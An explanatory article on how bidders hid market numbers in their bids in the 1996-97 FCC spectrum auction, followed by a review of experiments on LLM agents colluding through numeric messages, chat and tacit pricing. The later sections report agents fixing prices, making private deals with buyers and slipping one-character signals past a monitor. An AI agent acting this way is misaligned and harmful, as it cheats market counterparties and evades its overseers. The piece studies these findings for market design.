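# Designing agent marketplaces so that bids cannot carry hidden messages

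## How bidders hid messages in their bids

An agent marketplace is a market in which software agents represent some or all of the buyers and sellers. The agents discussed here are LLM agents, programs in which a large language model (the kind of system behind chat assistants) bids, trades or negotiates for an owner. The market operator sets the rules, receives the bids and decides what to publish. If the operator publishes bids while the bidding is still going on, bidders can use them to send each other messages, because each bidder picks a number that its rivals then read. Human bidders did this well before LLM agents existed, most openly in a sale of radio licences that the US government ran in 1996 and 1997.

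### Auction formats, efficiency and collusion

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits an offer that its rivals cannot see. In an ascending auction, bids are public and rise until nobody will bid higher. The best offer so far is the standing high bid, and a new bid must beat it by at least the minimum increment, which the operator sets. A simultaneous ascending auction sells many items at once in rounds, and every item stays open until a round passes in which nobody raises a bid on any of them. In a clock auction, the operator announces a price and keeps raising it, while bidders state only how much they want at each price. The sale ends when total demand no longer exceeds supply.

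The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses radio spectrum, chose an open format so that licences would go to whoever valued them most. The technology was so new that bidders were unsure of both its costs and its revenues, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998), the papers that settled three lawsuits over the auction. In an open auction, bidders could refine their estimates by watching one another and change plans as prices moved.

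Efficiency is the share of the greatest possible total value that an allocation achieves. Revenue is what the seller collects, and it can fall even when efficiency doesn't. *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities* (Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, 2001) gives an example with two bidders and two items. The first bidder values item A at 38 and item B at 8; the second values them at 36 and 29. If they compete, the first wins A at 36, the second wins B at 8, and the seller collects 44. If the second bidder instead gives up on A once its price reaches 8 and takes B for the minimum bid of 1, each item goes to the same bidder as before, so efficiency is still 100 percent, but the seller collects 9. In the paper's other example, the first bidder values the items at 96 and 72, and the second values them at 6 and 54. If they compete, the first bidder wins both items for a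 total of 60. If they split the items at 1 each, revenue drops to 2 and the total value falls from 168 to 150, an efficiency of 89 percent.

Bidders who hold prices down together are colluding. Explicit collusion requires an agreement, typically among a ring of bidders who meet before the sale. Bidders can also collude tacitly, without an explicit agreement, by keeping prices favourable to themselves through conduct that the others can observe. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) shows how little tacit collusion can require, using an example in which two bidders compete for two identical items in a clock auction. Each bidder values a second item as much as the first, and that value is private and drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. Bidders may reduce the quantity they want but may not increase it.

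Suppose that at price P one bidder has cut back to a single item while the other, whose value is v per item, still wants both. The second bidder can also cut back, which ends the sale at once and leaves it a profit of v − P. Or it can hold out until the rival quits, then pay the rival's full value for each of the two items. The expected profit from holding out here is (v − P)² / (100 − P), which can never exceed v − P because v is at most 100. For example, if v is 80 and the price is zero, cutting back yields 80 and holding out yields 64 on average. The second bidder therefore cuts back. The first bidder can foresee this, so it cuts back immediately, and the second does too by the same reasoning. The sale ends at a price of zero with one item each, although the bidder with the higher value should have had both.

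In a sealed version of this sale, with one price for all units, such a split and honest bidding are both stable outcomes. In the open version, only the split is stable under Cramton and Schwartz's assumptions about how bidders revise their beliefs. The open version lets bidders respond to each other's bids, and they use this to stop bidding early.

Two bidders can split two identical items without communicating, by taking one each. With hundreds of different licences, bidders who would all be happy to stop competing still have to work out who gets which. Cramton and Schwartz think this is why bidders in the spectrum auctions began sending messages.

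### The auction of blocks D, E and F

Between 26 August 1996 and 14 January 1997 the FCC sold licences for personal communications services, a family of mobile telephone services. It had divided the country into 493 numbered markets and offered three licences of equal bandwidth in each, named D, E and F, for a total of 1,479. The F licences were open only to smaller firms, which also got discounts and easy credit on them. The 153 registered bidders placed 23,157 bids over 276 rounds. After each round the FCC published every bid on every licence, with the bidder's name and the time of the bid. The minimum increment was usually between 5 and 15 percent, and above that minimum a bidder could offer any whole number of dollars.

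The last rule let bidders hide messages in their prices. When a licence costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, the final three digits barely affect the price, but they are enough to write the number of any of the 493 markets. Cramton and Schwartz call a bid that uses its final digits this way a code bid.

The leading example is Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. Two telephone companies, USWest and McLeod, wanted its D licence. McLeod also held the standing high bids on the E licences of two Iowa markets, Waterloo and Marshalltown, where nobody had bid against it since round 24.

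| Round | Rochester, block D | Waterloo, block E | Marshalltown, block E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod $287,000 | McLeod $56,000 |
| 46 | USWest $568,000 | | |
| 52 | McLeod $689,000 | | |
| 55 | USWest $723,000 | | |
| 58 | McLeod $795,000 | | |
| 59 | USWest $875,000 | USWest $313,378 | |
| 60 | | McLeod $345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod $963,000 | | |
| 64 | USWest $1,059,000 | | USWest $62,378 |
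| 65 | | | McLeod $69,000 |
| 68 | | AT&T $371,000 | |

Up to round 58 this was an ordinary contest. In round 59 USWest outbid McLeod in Rochester again and also bid $313,378 on Waterloo. Every bid in the table is in whole thousands except USWest's two Iowa bids. The last three digits, 378, were the number of the Rochester market, so McLeod could see that USWest was attacking it in Waterloo because it had bid on Rochester. McLeod took Waterloo back in round 60, at $58,000 more than its earlier bid, and bid on Rochester once more in round 62. USWest replied in round 64 with another Rochester bid and a bid of $62,378 on Marshalltown. McLeod recovered Marshalltown for an extra $13,000 and never bid on Rochester again.

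These were two of five Iowa markets where USWest punished McLeod in this way. As Klemperer (2002) points out, USWest paid nothing for the Iowa licences because McLeod later outbid it. USWest's risk was that McLeod might stop bidding and leave it with a licence it had not wanted.

Other bidders reduced even that risk. Omnipoint, another mobile company, was competing with NextWave for the F licence in Toledo, market 444. In round 170 Omnipoint bid $513,444 on Lancaster and $67,444 on Salisbury, two markets that mattered to NextWave, and withdrew both bids before the round ended. In the next round it bid $1,000 less on each. NextWave bid $514,000 and $68,000 in the same round to secure the two licences, and did not bid on Toledo. Neither company bid on any of the three licences after that.

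Mercury PCS, a Mississippi company, put market numbers at the end of its bids to threaten a rival. It was competing with a firm called High Plains for the F licence in Lubbock, Texas (market 264), while High Plains held the high bid in Amarillo (market 13). Chief Judge Ginsburg's opinion in *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2002) gives two of the bids. Mercury bid $1,375,013 for Lubbock, using Amarillo's number in the final digits as a warning. When High Plains bid on Lubbock again, Mercury punished it with a bid of $1,615,264 for Amarillo, ending in Lubbock's number. High Plains stopped bidding on Lubbock in round 128, and Mercury then stopped bidding on Amarillo.

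### What the digits added

A bidder can punish a rival without putting a code in its bid. NorthCoast and NextWave were trading bids for Canton, Ohio, when in round 161 NorthCoast offered $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, a licence on which NextWave had held the high bid since round 56. NextWave bought back its position for $1,473,000, which was $256,000 more than it had previously bid. NorthCoast then bid on Canton again and won it. The 011 ending was only a signature that NorthCoast put on many of its bids. Cramton and Schwartz call this a retaliating bid. The bidder bids on something that the rival wants and it does not, and relies on the timing to make the reason clear.

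The timing of a bid is not always enough to show a rival that it is a message. The Justice Department's lawyers listed innocent and less innocent reasons why a company might suddenly bid in a new market. It may have wanted the licence all along, changed its business plan or spotted a bargain. It may be bidding only to keep its right to bid later, since the FCC's rules took that right away from inactive bidders. Or it may be raising a rival's costs or sending a message. A rival who sees only the bid has to guess which reason applies. The code removes that guesswork, and the Department believed it had no other function.

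To see how much this clarity helped, Cramton and Schwartz searched all the bids by computer for the pattern of a punishment, then checked the candidates by hand. They confirmed 37 bouts, each of which could span several rounds and markets. They counted a bout as successful if, within five rounds, the punisher placed the winning bid on the licence it wanted.

| | Bouts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
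| With code bids | 23 | 12 |
| Without code bids | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 37 | 19 |

Punishment worked about half the time, with or without the trailing digits. The counts are small, and selecting the cases took some judgement. Cramton and Schwartz looked for codes throughout the auction but for uncoded retaliation only after round 40. They left out some cases in which a single uncoded bid worked at once, because that might be coincidence. This lowers the apparent success rate of uncoded retaliation. They also left out punishments that failed and had no follow-up, which raises it. Still, there is no evidence in the counts that retaliation depends on the digits. AT&T seems to have reached the same view. It used a code once, around round 20, and none in its three later bouts. Cramton and Schwartz guess that a company of its size had much to lose by attracting the FCC's attention.

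Six bidders (AT&T, USWest, Mercury, Omnipoint, NorthCoast and 21st Century Bidding) started 32 of the 37 bouts. They won 476 licences, or about 40 percent of the spectrum when each licence is weighted by the population it covers.

### What it cost the seller

Cramton and Schwartz first estimated the loss licence by licence. They took the 473 markets in which nobody had won a licence by signalling and fitted a regression, a formula that relates price to the features of a market: what its licences had fetched in earlier auctions, how many bidders bid in the first five rounds, population density and growth, and household income. They then used it to predict what the licences won by signalling should have cost. The shortfall was $17.5 million by one method and $12.3 million by another, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. A cruder calculation, which assumes that bidding on those licences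 would have continued for another six increments, gives about $23 million. The seller also gained about $5.5 million, because punishing bids raised prices in the punished markets. On these figures, code bidding cost the Treasury around 1 percent of its takings at most.

The authors do not believe this. Their first objection is that the sample is skewed towards hotly contested licences. A bidder has no need to punish a rival who has already given way, so visible signalling occurs where two bidders badly want the same licence and have already driven up its price. The price of the Rochester licence, for example, rose from $568,000 to $1,059,000 before McLeod stopped bidding. Such a licence can look fully priced even if it sold for less than it would have in an honest contest.

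The other objection is more fundamental. A threat that works leaves no trace in the record, because the rival never bids. If fear of retaliation kept bidders out of each other's markets nationwide, then prices were also too low in the markets without visible signals, which the paper uses as its benchmark. The paper compares this mistake to concluding, from the low prices during a price war, that price wars don't help a cartel keep prices high.

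The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (1998), issued against USWest over a different incident in the same auction, contains direct evidence of such fear. According to the notice, the head of USWest's bidding team had not wanted to bid against a company called Western because he thought it was a vindictive bidder and expected it to retaliate in markets that were important to USWest. When his team outbid Western in Olympia, Washington, without his knowledge, he left his counterpart a voicemail explaining that one of USWest's bids had been a mistake.

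Cramton and Schwartz also compared prices by bidder rather than by licence. On blocks D and E, the six bidders who regularly signalled paid about $2.50 per person in the licence area, while everyone else paid $4.34. On block F, where Cramton and Schwartz say competition was much stiffer, the signallers paid $1.67 and the others paid $1.65.

Part of the price gap on blocks D and E is due to Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16 per person. Without Sprint, the average for non-signallers drops to $3.58. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between markets, signallers paid an estimated $3.06 and other bidders $4.41, a discount of about 31 percent. The same analysis gives a smaller discount on block F, $1.23 against $1.47, with weaker statistical support.

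This comparison rests on only six firms, and AT&T alone accounts for 223 of their 476 licences. AT&T's weight does not inflate the result, since it paid more per head than the other five. But firms willing to use such tactics may also have been better or more patient buyers in other respects, and a regression on market features cannot rule that out. Cramton and Schwartz conclude only that the indirect losses may be large, and they describe their evidence on the bidders' intentions as circumstantial. Their caution seems right, because although the loss on the licences that bidders visibly fought over was small, the loss from fights that never took place could have been many times greater, and the auction data are not enough to determine its size.

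Laboratory experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the experimenter knows what each item is worth to each bidder. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk had fixed groups of two or five people bid in up to 25 successive auctions of two items. The bidders could communicate only through their bids. Pairs often colluded, and did so more readily once they had experience with the same set-up. Groups of five showed no sign of collusion. These results fit the contrast between the blocks in the FCC's auction and suggest the danger is greatest where only two serious bidders remain for an item, as in Rochester and Lubbock.

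### The legal response

High Plains complained to the FCC while the auction was still running. An FCC rule forbade applicants to disclose their bids or bidding strategies to one another in any manner. On 28 October 1997, in *Mercury PCS II, LLC*, the FCC proposed to fine Mercury $650,000 for breaking this rule through the numbers at the end of its bids. According to RCR Wireless News' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*, that was $50,000 for each improper signal, which implies thirteen signals. A letter from the FCC (1998) to High Plains's lawyer says the staff had found signalling in nine of Mercury's 32 markets. The staff still granted Mercury the nine licences eight days after the FCC proposed the fine.

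Mercury admitted the practice but argued that it was common and that no rule prohibited it. In 1998 the FCC withdrew the $650,000 penalty on the ground that Mercury had not had fair warning, so the company never had to pay. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk still described the penalty as a fine in 2001.

High Plains went to court to have Mercury's licences taken away and lost in January 2002. Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, thought the rule probably did cover coded bids. But the court had to decide only whether the FCC could reasonably find its own rule unclear, and it held that the FCC could. A rule against disclosing bids is hard to read literally in an auction whose operator publishes every bid after each round. Before the auction, the FCC had worried that open bidding might help bidders enforce bargains they had made elsewhere, but it had not foreseen that they might make the bargains through the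 bids themselves. To the extent that it had considered bidders informing each other through their bids, it had seen this as an advantage of the format.

The FCC had no such difficulty when bidders talked to each other directly. It proposed a $1.2 million penalty against USWest for the voicemail about Olympia and the conduct that followed, nearly twice the figure for Mercury's thirteen coded bids.

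The Justice Department relied on antitrust law instead. On 10 November 1998 it sued Mercury, Omnipoint and 21st Century Bidding for agreeing with rivals not to compete, and filed settlements with all three the same day. *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998) names Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock as the places where the government had received too little. Joel Klein, head of the antitrust division, called the coded invitations "as clear and unmistakable as those traditionally made in person or by phone".

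The terms were mild. For ten years the companies could not agree with rivals on prices or on who would get which licence, could not put information identifying a licence into a bid, and had to run a compliance programme. The Department asked for no damages, because a trial would have been costly and risky. The first judgment to take effect, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1999), records that there was no trial and no admission.

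The ban on licence-identifying information covers code bids but not signals sent without a code, which were the other half of what Cramton and Schwartz found. NorthCoast's bid on Harrisburg, for example, contained no market number. To prosecute a bid like that, the government would have to use the general ban on agreements and prove an agreement from the pattern of bidding alone, and the Department had itself explained that a single bid can have many innocent reasons.

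The FCC meanwhile stopped bidders from choosing digits freely by making them pick from a short list of permitted amounts, called a bid menu. In later auctions it also used anonymous bidding, in which rivals cannot see who placed a bid. Cramton and Schwartz expected retaliatory bids to continue under the menu, since a company can still raise the price of a licence it does not want. Based on their data, they recommended more competition, which the FCC could have encouraged by extending the small firms' discounts to blocks D and E, where the signallers had bought most cheaply.

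## What language-model agents do with numbers, bids and chat

Bidders in the FCC's auction worked out for themselves that a price could carry a market number. Experiments with LLM agents only partly show whether software would do the same. Agents told to communicate in numbers produce numbers with a clear pattern, and many agents given a chat channel use it to fix prices. Some groups of agents reach high prices without any messages. A market operator needs to treat these as separate problems, because limiting the digits in a bid doesn't prevent price fixing over chat, and closing the chat channel doesn't stop agents from reaching high prices separately.

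As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which LLM agents bid in an auction and researchers check whether the amounts carry messages like those in Rochester and Lubbock. Such a test would not be hard to set up, since researchers already use LLM agents as stand-ins for human bidders, as in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025). The most recent work on code bids, *Analysis of Supply Information, Code Bidding, and Efficiency* (2026), is about eNAM, India's digital market for farm produce, rather than LLM agents. The closest evidence comes from simple games.

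### Messages made of numbers

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, let pairs of LLM agents send each other only numbers. The agents played four standard two-player games. In each game, both players decide whether to cooperate, and each player's payoff depends on both decisions.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
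| Prisoner's Dilemma (penalties) | 1 each | 5 for the cooperator, 0 for the other | 3 each |
| Snowdrift (rewards) | 3 each | 1 for the cooperator, 5 for the other | 0 each |
| Stag Hunt (rewards) | 4 each | 0 for the cooperator, 3 for the other | 2 each |
| Harmony (rewards) | 5 each | 2 for the cooperator, 3 for the other | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, a player does better by not cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by cooperating in Harmony. In Stag Hunt the best choice is to match the other player, and in Snowdrift it is to do the opposite. A message could therefore help most in Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, where a player benefits from knowing what the other will do.

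Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3, in versions from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers told each agent whether it was cooperative or selfish, but not which its partner was. The first agent wrote a message, the second read it and wrote its own, and then both made their choices. In the main condition, a message had to be exactly ten numbers of at most three digits each, with no explanation. Each number could therefore be as long as the 378 that USWest wrote. Another version used hexadecimal (base-16) numbers, which use the letters A to F as extra digits. The researchers gave the numbers no meaning in either version.

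The experiment had two kinds of control. In one, the prompt asked the agent for ten random numbers without mentioning communication. In the other, a random number generator supplied the numbers. Some other pairs wrote to each other in English, and some sent nothing. The researchers ran every combination 50 times as a single game and 20 times as a series of ten rounds, for a total of 26,880 games.

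Buscemi and colleagues used normalised entropy to measure how far the messages departed from randomness. Entropy describes how evenly a sender spreads its choices over the symbols it uses (here, numbers). If symbol *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of all the symbols sent, the entropy is H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. Dividing by log *m*, where *m* is the number of different symbols that appeared, gives a score between 0 and 1. When only two symbols appear, the score is 1 if each makes up half the total and 0.47 if one makes up 90 percent.

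These are the scores for GPT-4o's ordinary decimal numbers in single games:

| Source of the numbers | Harmony | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked for a message | 0.449 | 0.481 | 0.497 | 0.394 |
| GPT-4o, asked for random numbers | 0.955 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.960 |
| Random number generator | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

(The generator falls short of 1 only because 3,000 draws from about a thousand possible values never come out perfectly even.)

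GPT-4o took most of its numbers from the payoffs of the game. In Harmony, 65 percent of the numbers it sent were 5, the reward for mutual cooperation, and in the ten-round version this rose to 83 percent. Its most common number was 3 in Snowdrift and 4 in Stag Hunt, again the rewards for mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 and 0 together made up 82 percent. The other models also stuck to a few numbers. Across all four, the five most common decimal numbers accounted for between 65 and 100 percent of those sent in single games. Hexadecimal messages were more varied, especially from GPT-4o, whose five most common never exceeded 18 percent of the total in single games.

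Playing ten rounds usually concentrated the decimal messages further. The clearest exception for GPT-4o was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where entropy rose from 0.394 to 0.624. However, Buscemi and colleagues reported 0.429 for the same condition in an earlier version of the study, published in January 2026 and covering only GPT-4o, so this exception is weak evidence.

A low entropy score does not show that an agent's numbers carry meaning or that the agent was trying to communicate. An agent that sent only fives would score 0 and tell its partner nothing. The January version concluded that stable structure appeared only when the prompt told agents to use the numbers for communication. The later experiments support this for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The difference is less clear for Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5, because their supposedly random numbers were so patterned that in some games they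 overlapped with their messages. Buscemi and colleagues recommend that monitors compare an agent's numbers with a truly random baseline. That would detect the patterned messages in their games, but it would also flag an agent that is merely bad at producing random numbers.

### Whether the other agent reacted

A message only works if the receiver's behaviour depends on it. To test this, Buscemi and colleagues reduced each message to its most frequent number and calculated the mutual information between that number and the receiver's choice. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero if the two are unrelated. Small samples can produce some mutual information by chance, so the researchers shuffled the messages among the games 300 times and recalculated it each time. They counted a result as significant if fewer than 5 percent of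 the shuffles gave a value at least as high as the real one.

They ran this test separately for each combination of model, game, pair of personalities and number format, leaving out combinations with too little data or in which the agents always made the same choice.

| Source of the numbers | Significant in single games | Significant in ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Agents asked for a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
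| Agents asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Random number generator | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone should produce about three significant results in sixty. The generator's numbers produced no more than that, and the agents' own numbers produced far more. In single games, though, it made no difference whether the sender had been trying to communicate, and receivers' choices were linked to "random" numbers at least as often as to messages. The instruction changed what the senders wrote much more than whether the receivers' choices followed it.

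The counts may overstate how much the agents reacted to each other in pairs that combined a cooperative agent with a selfish one. In the most common Snowdrift exchange, the cooperative agent sent ten threes and cooperated, while the selfish agent sent ten fives and did not. Because the test pools both agents' choices, receiving fives is correlated with cooperating even if the agents ignored each other. If the messages were shuffled across the whole pool, this correlation would look like a reaction, and the published description of the shuffling does not rule that out. The random number generator cannot reveal the error, because its numbers are unrelated to which agent is selfish.

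Single exchanges are more convincing. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative agent sent the first ten Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it), ending at 55. The selfish agent replied with the same series shifted forward two places, ending in 89 and 144. It had clearly processed the message but still chose not to cooperate.

The agents did not develop a common code. In 18 of 50 Stag Hunt games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent fours and the selfish agent sent threes. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of those games and refused in the other nine, so its fours did not predict its choice.

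The messages changed how agents played, and the effect depended on the model. When a cooperative GPT-4o agent met a selfish one in Stag Hunt, the pair made the cooperative choice 35 percent of the time with numerical messages and 52 percent with none. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the figures were 34 and 49 percent. Two selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 53 percent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they exchanged numbers, but only 2 percent when they wrote in English. Mistral Large agents mostly played as their assigned personalities implied, but randomly generated numbers cut cooperation between two cooperative agents from 95 to 59 percent.

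Buscemi and colleagues explain this by each model's default way of playing. DeepSeek-V3 tends to cooperate even as a selfish agent, and numerical messages hardly changed that. In the last of ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 96 percent of the time in the numerical conditions and 18 percent in English. GPT-4o's default play is closer to what game theory predicts, so the same messages affect it differently. An operator therefore can't rely on one typical change in behaviour to detect signalling.

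All of these were instructed messages, and none of the games was an auction. The researchers gave each agent a field to fill in and a prompt saying that the numbers were a message, and sending them was free. A bidder in an auction has to notice for itself that spare digits can carry a message, choose a code its rival will recognise, and risk having to pay the amount it bids. The agents' habit of borrowing numbers from the situation probably carries over best. USWest and McLeod both had the FCC's list of market numbers, just as the agents in these games shared a table of payoffs. If LLM agents ever start to put codes in their bids, the obvious sources are lot numbers and other figures in the auction's documents, though this is an untested guess.

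### Agreements by chat

Agents with a chat channel don't need a numerical code. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) set up a market with five buyers and five sellers, all LLM agents. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, the prices at which they are willing to sell. Each seller could sell one lot of metal per round, which cost the seller $80, and each buyer valued a lot at $100. At the end of each round, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded at the average of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask. A session lasted 30 rounds.

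The researchers told each seller to secure the greatest possible profit for its company. For this comparison, they ran twenty sessions, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for the agents. In ten of them, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers, though the prompt did not suggest using it to collude. The researchers then added two kinds of pressure to the sessions with chat: a monitor that read the messages and could punish collusion, and a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that did not keep their margins up.

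| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |
| Chat | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| Chat with monitor | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 (258 to 481) |
| Chat with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 (200 to 593) |
| Chat with both | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $450 (326 to 579) |

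The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. Chat raised the average price by $2.81, or about 3 percent, but the intervals overlap. Its effect was clearer in other measures. With chat, the sellers' asks were higher and grew more alike as the session went on. Another language model scored the sellers' private reasoning for signs of coordination, and its scores were significantly higher when chat was available.

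Even so, the sellers who could chat earned less. Dividing profit by the average margin over cost suggests that they sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots per session, compared with about 79 for sellers without chat. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it fits Agrawal and colleagues' report that sellers held out for high prices. Every lot sold creates $20 of value however the two sides divide it, so collusion reduced the market's efficiency mostly by preventing trades.

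With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 balances supply and demand. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between cost and value, but an average of $90.52 is weak evidence of collusion by itself. The messages and the reasoning behind them matter more. The chief executive's note affected prices much more than chat did, even when the monitor was present. The note was only a few sentences in the owner's prompt, which the operator never sees.

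If the monitor found clear collusion, it limited all sellers to messages of five characters or fewer. The limit seems to have helped, since prices fell and became less alike. Some sellers still tried to coordinate with a single character, such as a downward arrow or a tilde, which Agrawal and colleagues read as proposals to lower prices or leave them alone. They also mention that sellers could signal through the price itself, for example by lowering an ask by one cent while the market was stuck. Their experiment did not isolate such signals or test whether other sellers understood them.

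*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a smaller market in which three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. Bids were sealed, so agents could see past trades but not each other's current bids. They could message any buyer or seller and were told to maximise cumulative profit. The prompts did not mention coordination, but each agent was told that it was a pure execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, which may have encouraged it to leave legal concerns to someone else.

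Sellers run by models from every major developer proposed minimum prices to one another, and some arranged to take turns at the best trades. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each game from 0 to 10 for signs of illegal conduct. The share of games scoring 7 or more was highest for Grok 4, at 75 percent, and lowest for Grok 3 Beta, at 19 percent. It was 71 percent for DeepSeek R1, 39 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 23 percent for GPT-4o.

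These percentages are based on one model's ratings of what the agents wrote, and that model was also among those tested (it gave its own games a rate of 51 percent). The experiment had no comparison games without chat, so it does not show how much the agreements raised prices, only that sealing the bids does not prevent them if bidders can talk. Blocking messages between sellers did not end the arrangements, because some sellers then made private deals with buyers. In one game, a Claude Opus 4 seller confirmed that it would ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52, and repeated the scheme six times.

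An operator who reads every message may still miss an agreement, because models can hide information in prose that looks ordinary.

### High prices without messages

Agents can also reach prices that suit them by sending only their bids or offers. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had LLM agents set prices for competing shops over repeated rounds. The agents quickly settled on prices and profits above the competitive level. Agrawal and colleagues put that difference at 30 to 40 percent. Simpler learning algorithms can do the same, but they may need hundreds of thousands of rounds, while GPT-4 agents needed about a hundred. Fish and colleagues found similar results in first-price auctions with two bidders, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

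Small changes in the prompt had large effects on prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which repeats the experiment with a newer model, describes the two prompts that Fish and colleagues compared. One emphasised long-run profit, and the other reminded the agent that a lower price can increase the quantity sold. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first produced much higher ones, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. Agents given the first prompt already understood that lower prices sell more, so the reminder seems to have changed how much weight agents gave to that fact, not whether they knew it. Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

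Fish and colleagues also examined the agents' reasoning and found that concern about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. That concern resembles the fear of retaliation that kept USWest's bidding chief away from Western in the FCC's auction. An agent that expects its rival to respond to a price cut with a cut of its own has a reason not to cut, even if the two exchange no coded messages.

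LLM agents can also divide markets among themselves, as the spectrum bidders did. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents sold several products and chose how much of each to supply, with the price depending on the total supplied. They tended to specialise in different products and leave each other's alone.

*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (November 2025) is the work closest to an auction operator's problem. In its repeated Dutch auctions, a platform raised the payout it offered to LLM agents until one accepted, so the platform paid more if they all held out. The agents could not communicate, yet when there were few bidders, prices were consistently better for them than competition would allow. Prices returned to the competitive level as the number of bidders grew. Some agents appear to have coordinated on an obvious moment to accept, and others waited, in line with the incentives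 in the paper's model.

A textbook argument shows why larger groups of bidders find it harder to keep holding out. Suppose *n* bidders gain a total of G in every auction by holding out and share it equally, so each earns G/*n* per auction for as long as this lasts. A bidder that accepts slightly early takes nearly all of G once, after which everyone competes and the gain disappears. If a bidder values income in the next auction at δ times the same income today, holding out is worth G/(*n*(1 − δ)) in total, which is at least G when δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With two bidders δ need only be 0.5, but with ten it must be at least 0.9. Bidders in a larger group must therefore be much more patient, and in practice the group also has more members who might misjudge the situation.

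The experimental pattern matches what Kwasnica and Sherstyuk found with people, who often colluded in pairs but not in groups of five. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also finds that collusion without messages weakens when there are more sellers or the agents differ from each other. On this evidence, at least against this kind of collusion, an operator gains more from attracting additional serious bidders than from any rule about digits.

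High prices do not prove collusion. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments with LLM agents in place of people. The agents' markets were less efficient than human markets and approached the equilibrium price more slowly or never reached it. A price can therefore be away from equilibrium because the agents trade badly. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) includes simulations where profits exceed the competitive level because of coordination and others where they do so for unrelated reasons. Identifying collusion therefore requires evidence of how the agents respond to each other, such as the worries about price wars that Fish and colleagues found, as well as price data.

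### Agents that run on the same model

Two owners who have never met may use the same model to bid for them. Their agents might then make similar choices without reacting to each other, because similar inputs lead to similar outputs.

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyzes mathematically how prices could rise when two sellers take pricing advice from the same LLM. The LLM has some propensity to recommend high prices, and its output fidelity measures how closely its recommendations follow that propensity. The provider retrains the LLM on the results from time to time.

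A rough explanation is that when fidelity is low, one seller often gets a recommendation to price high while the other gets a recommendation to price low. The high price loses customers, so retraining makes the model less likely to recommend it. When fidelity is high, both sellers tend to get the high recommendation. Neither undercuts the other, so the high price does well and retraining makes the model more likely to recommend it.

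Cao and Hu find that competition is the only long-run outcome below a critical level of fidelity. Above that level, the market can settle at either competitive or collusive prices, depending on the model's starting propensity. With perfect fidelity, the sellers end up colluding fully unless the propensity starts at an extreme. Retraining on larger batches of results makes the outcome more predictable, because luck averages out. The range of starting points from which either outcome is possible is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the range.

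Companies often want high fidelity for innocent reasons, since it makes a system's behaviour reproducible. The occasional low recommendation also gives the sellers plausible deniability. In a revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu add that anything that weakens the link between the model's tendency and the sellers' prices pushes the market towards competition, such as sellers using different providers or following the advice less strictly. These results are theoretical, cover only two sellers, and depend on the provider retraining the model on market results.

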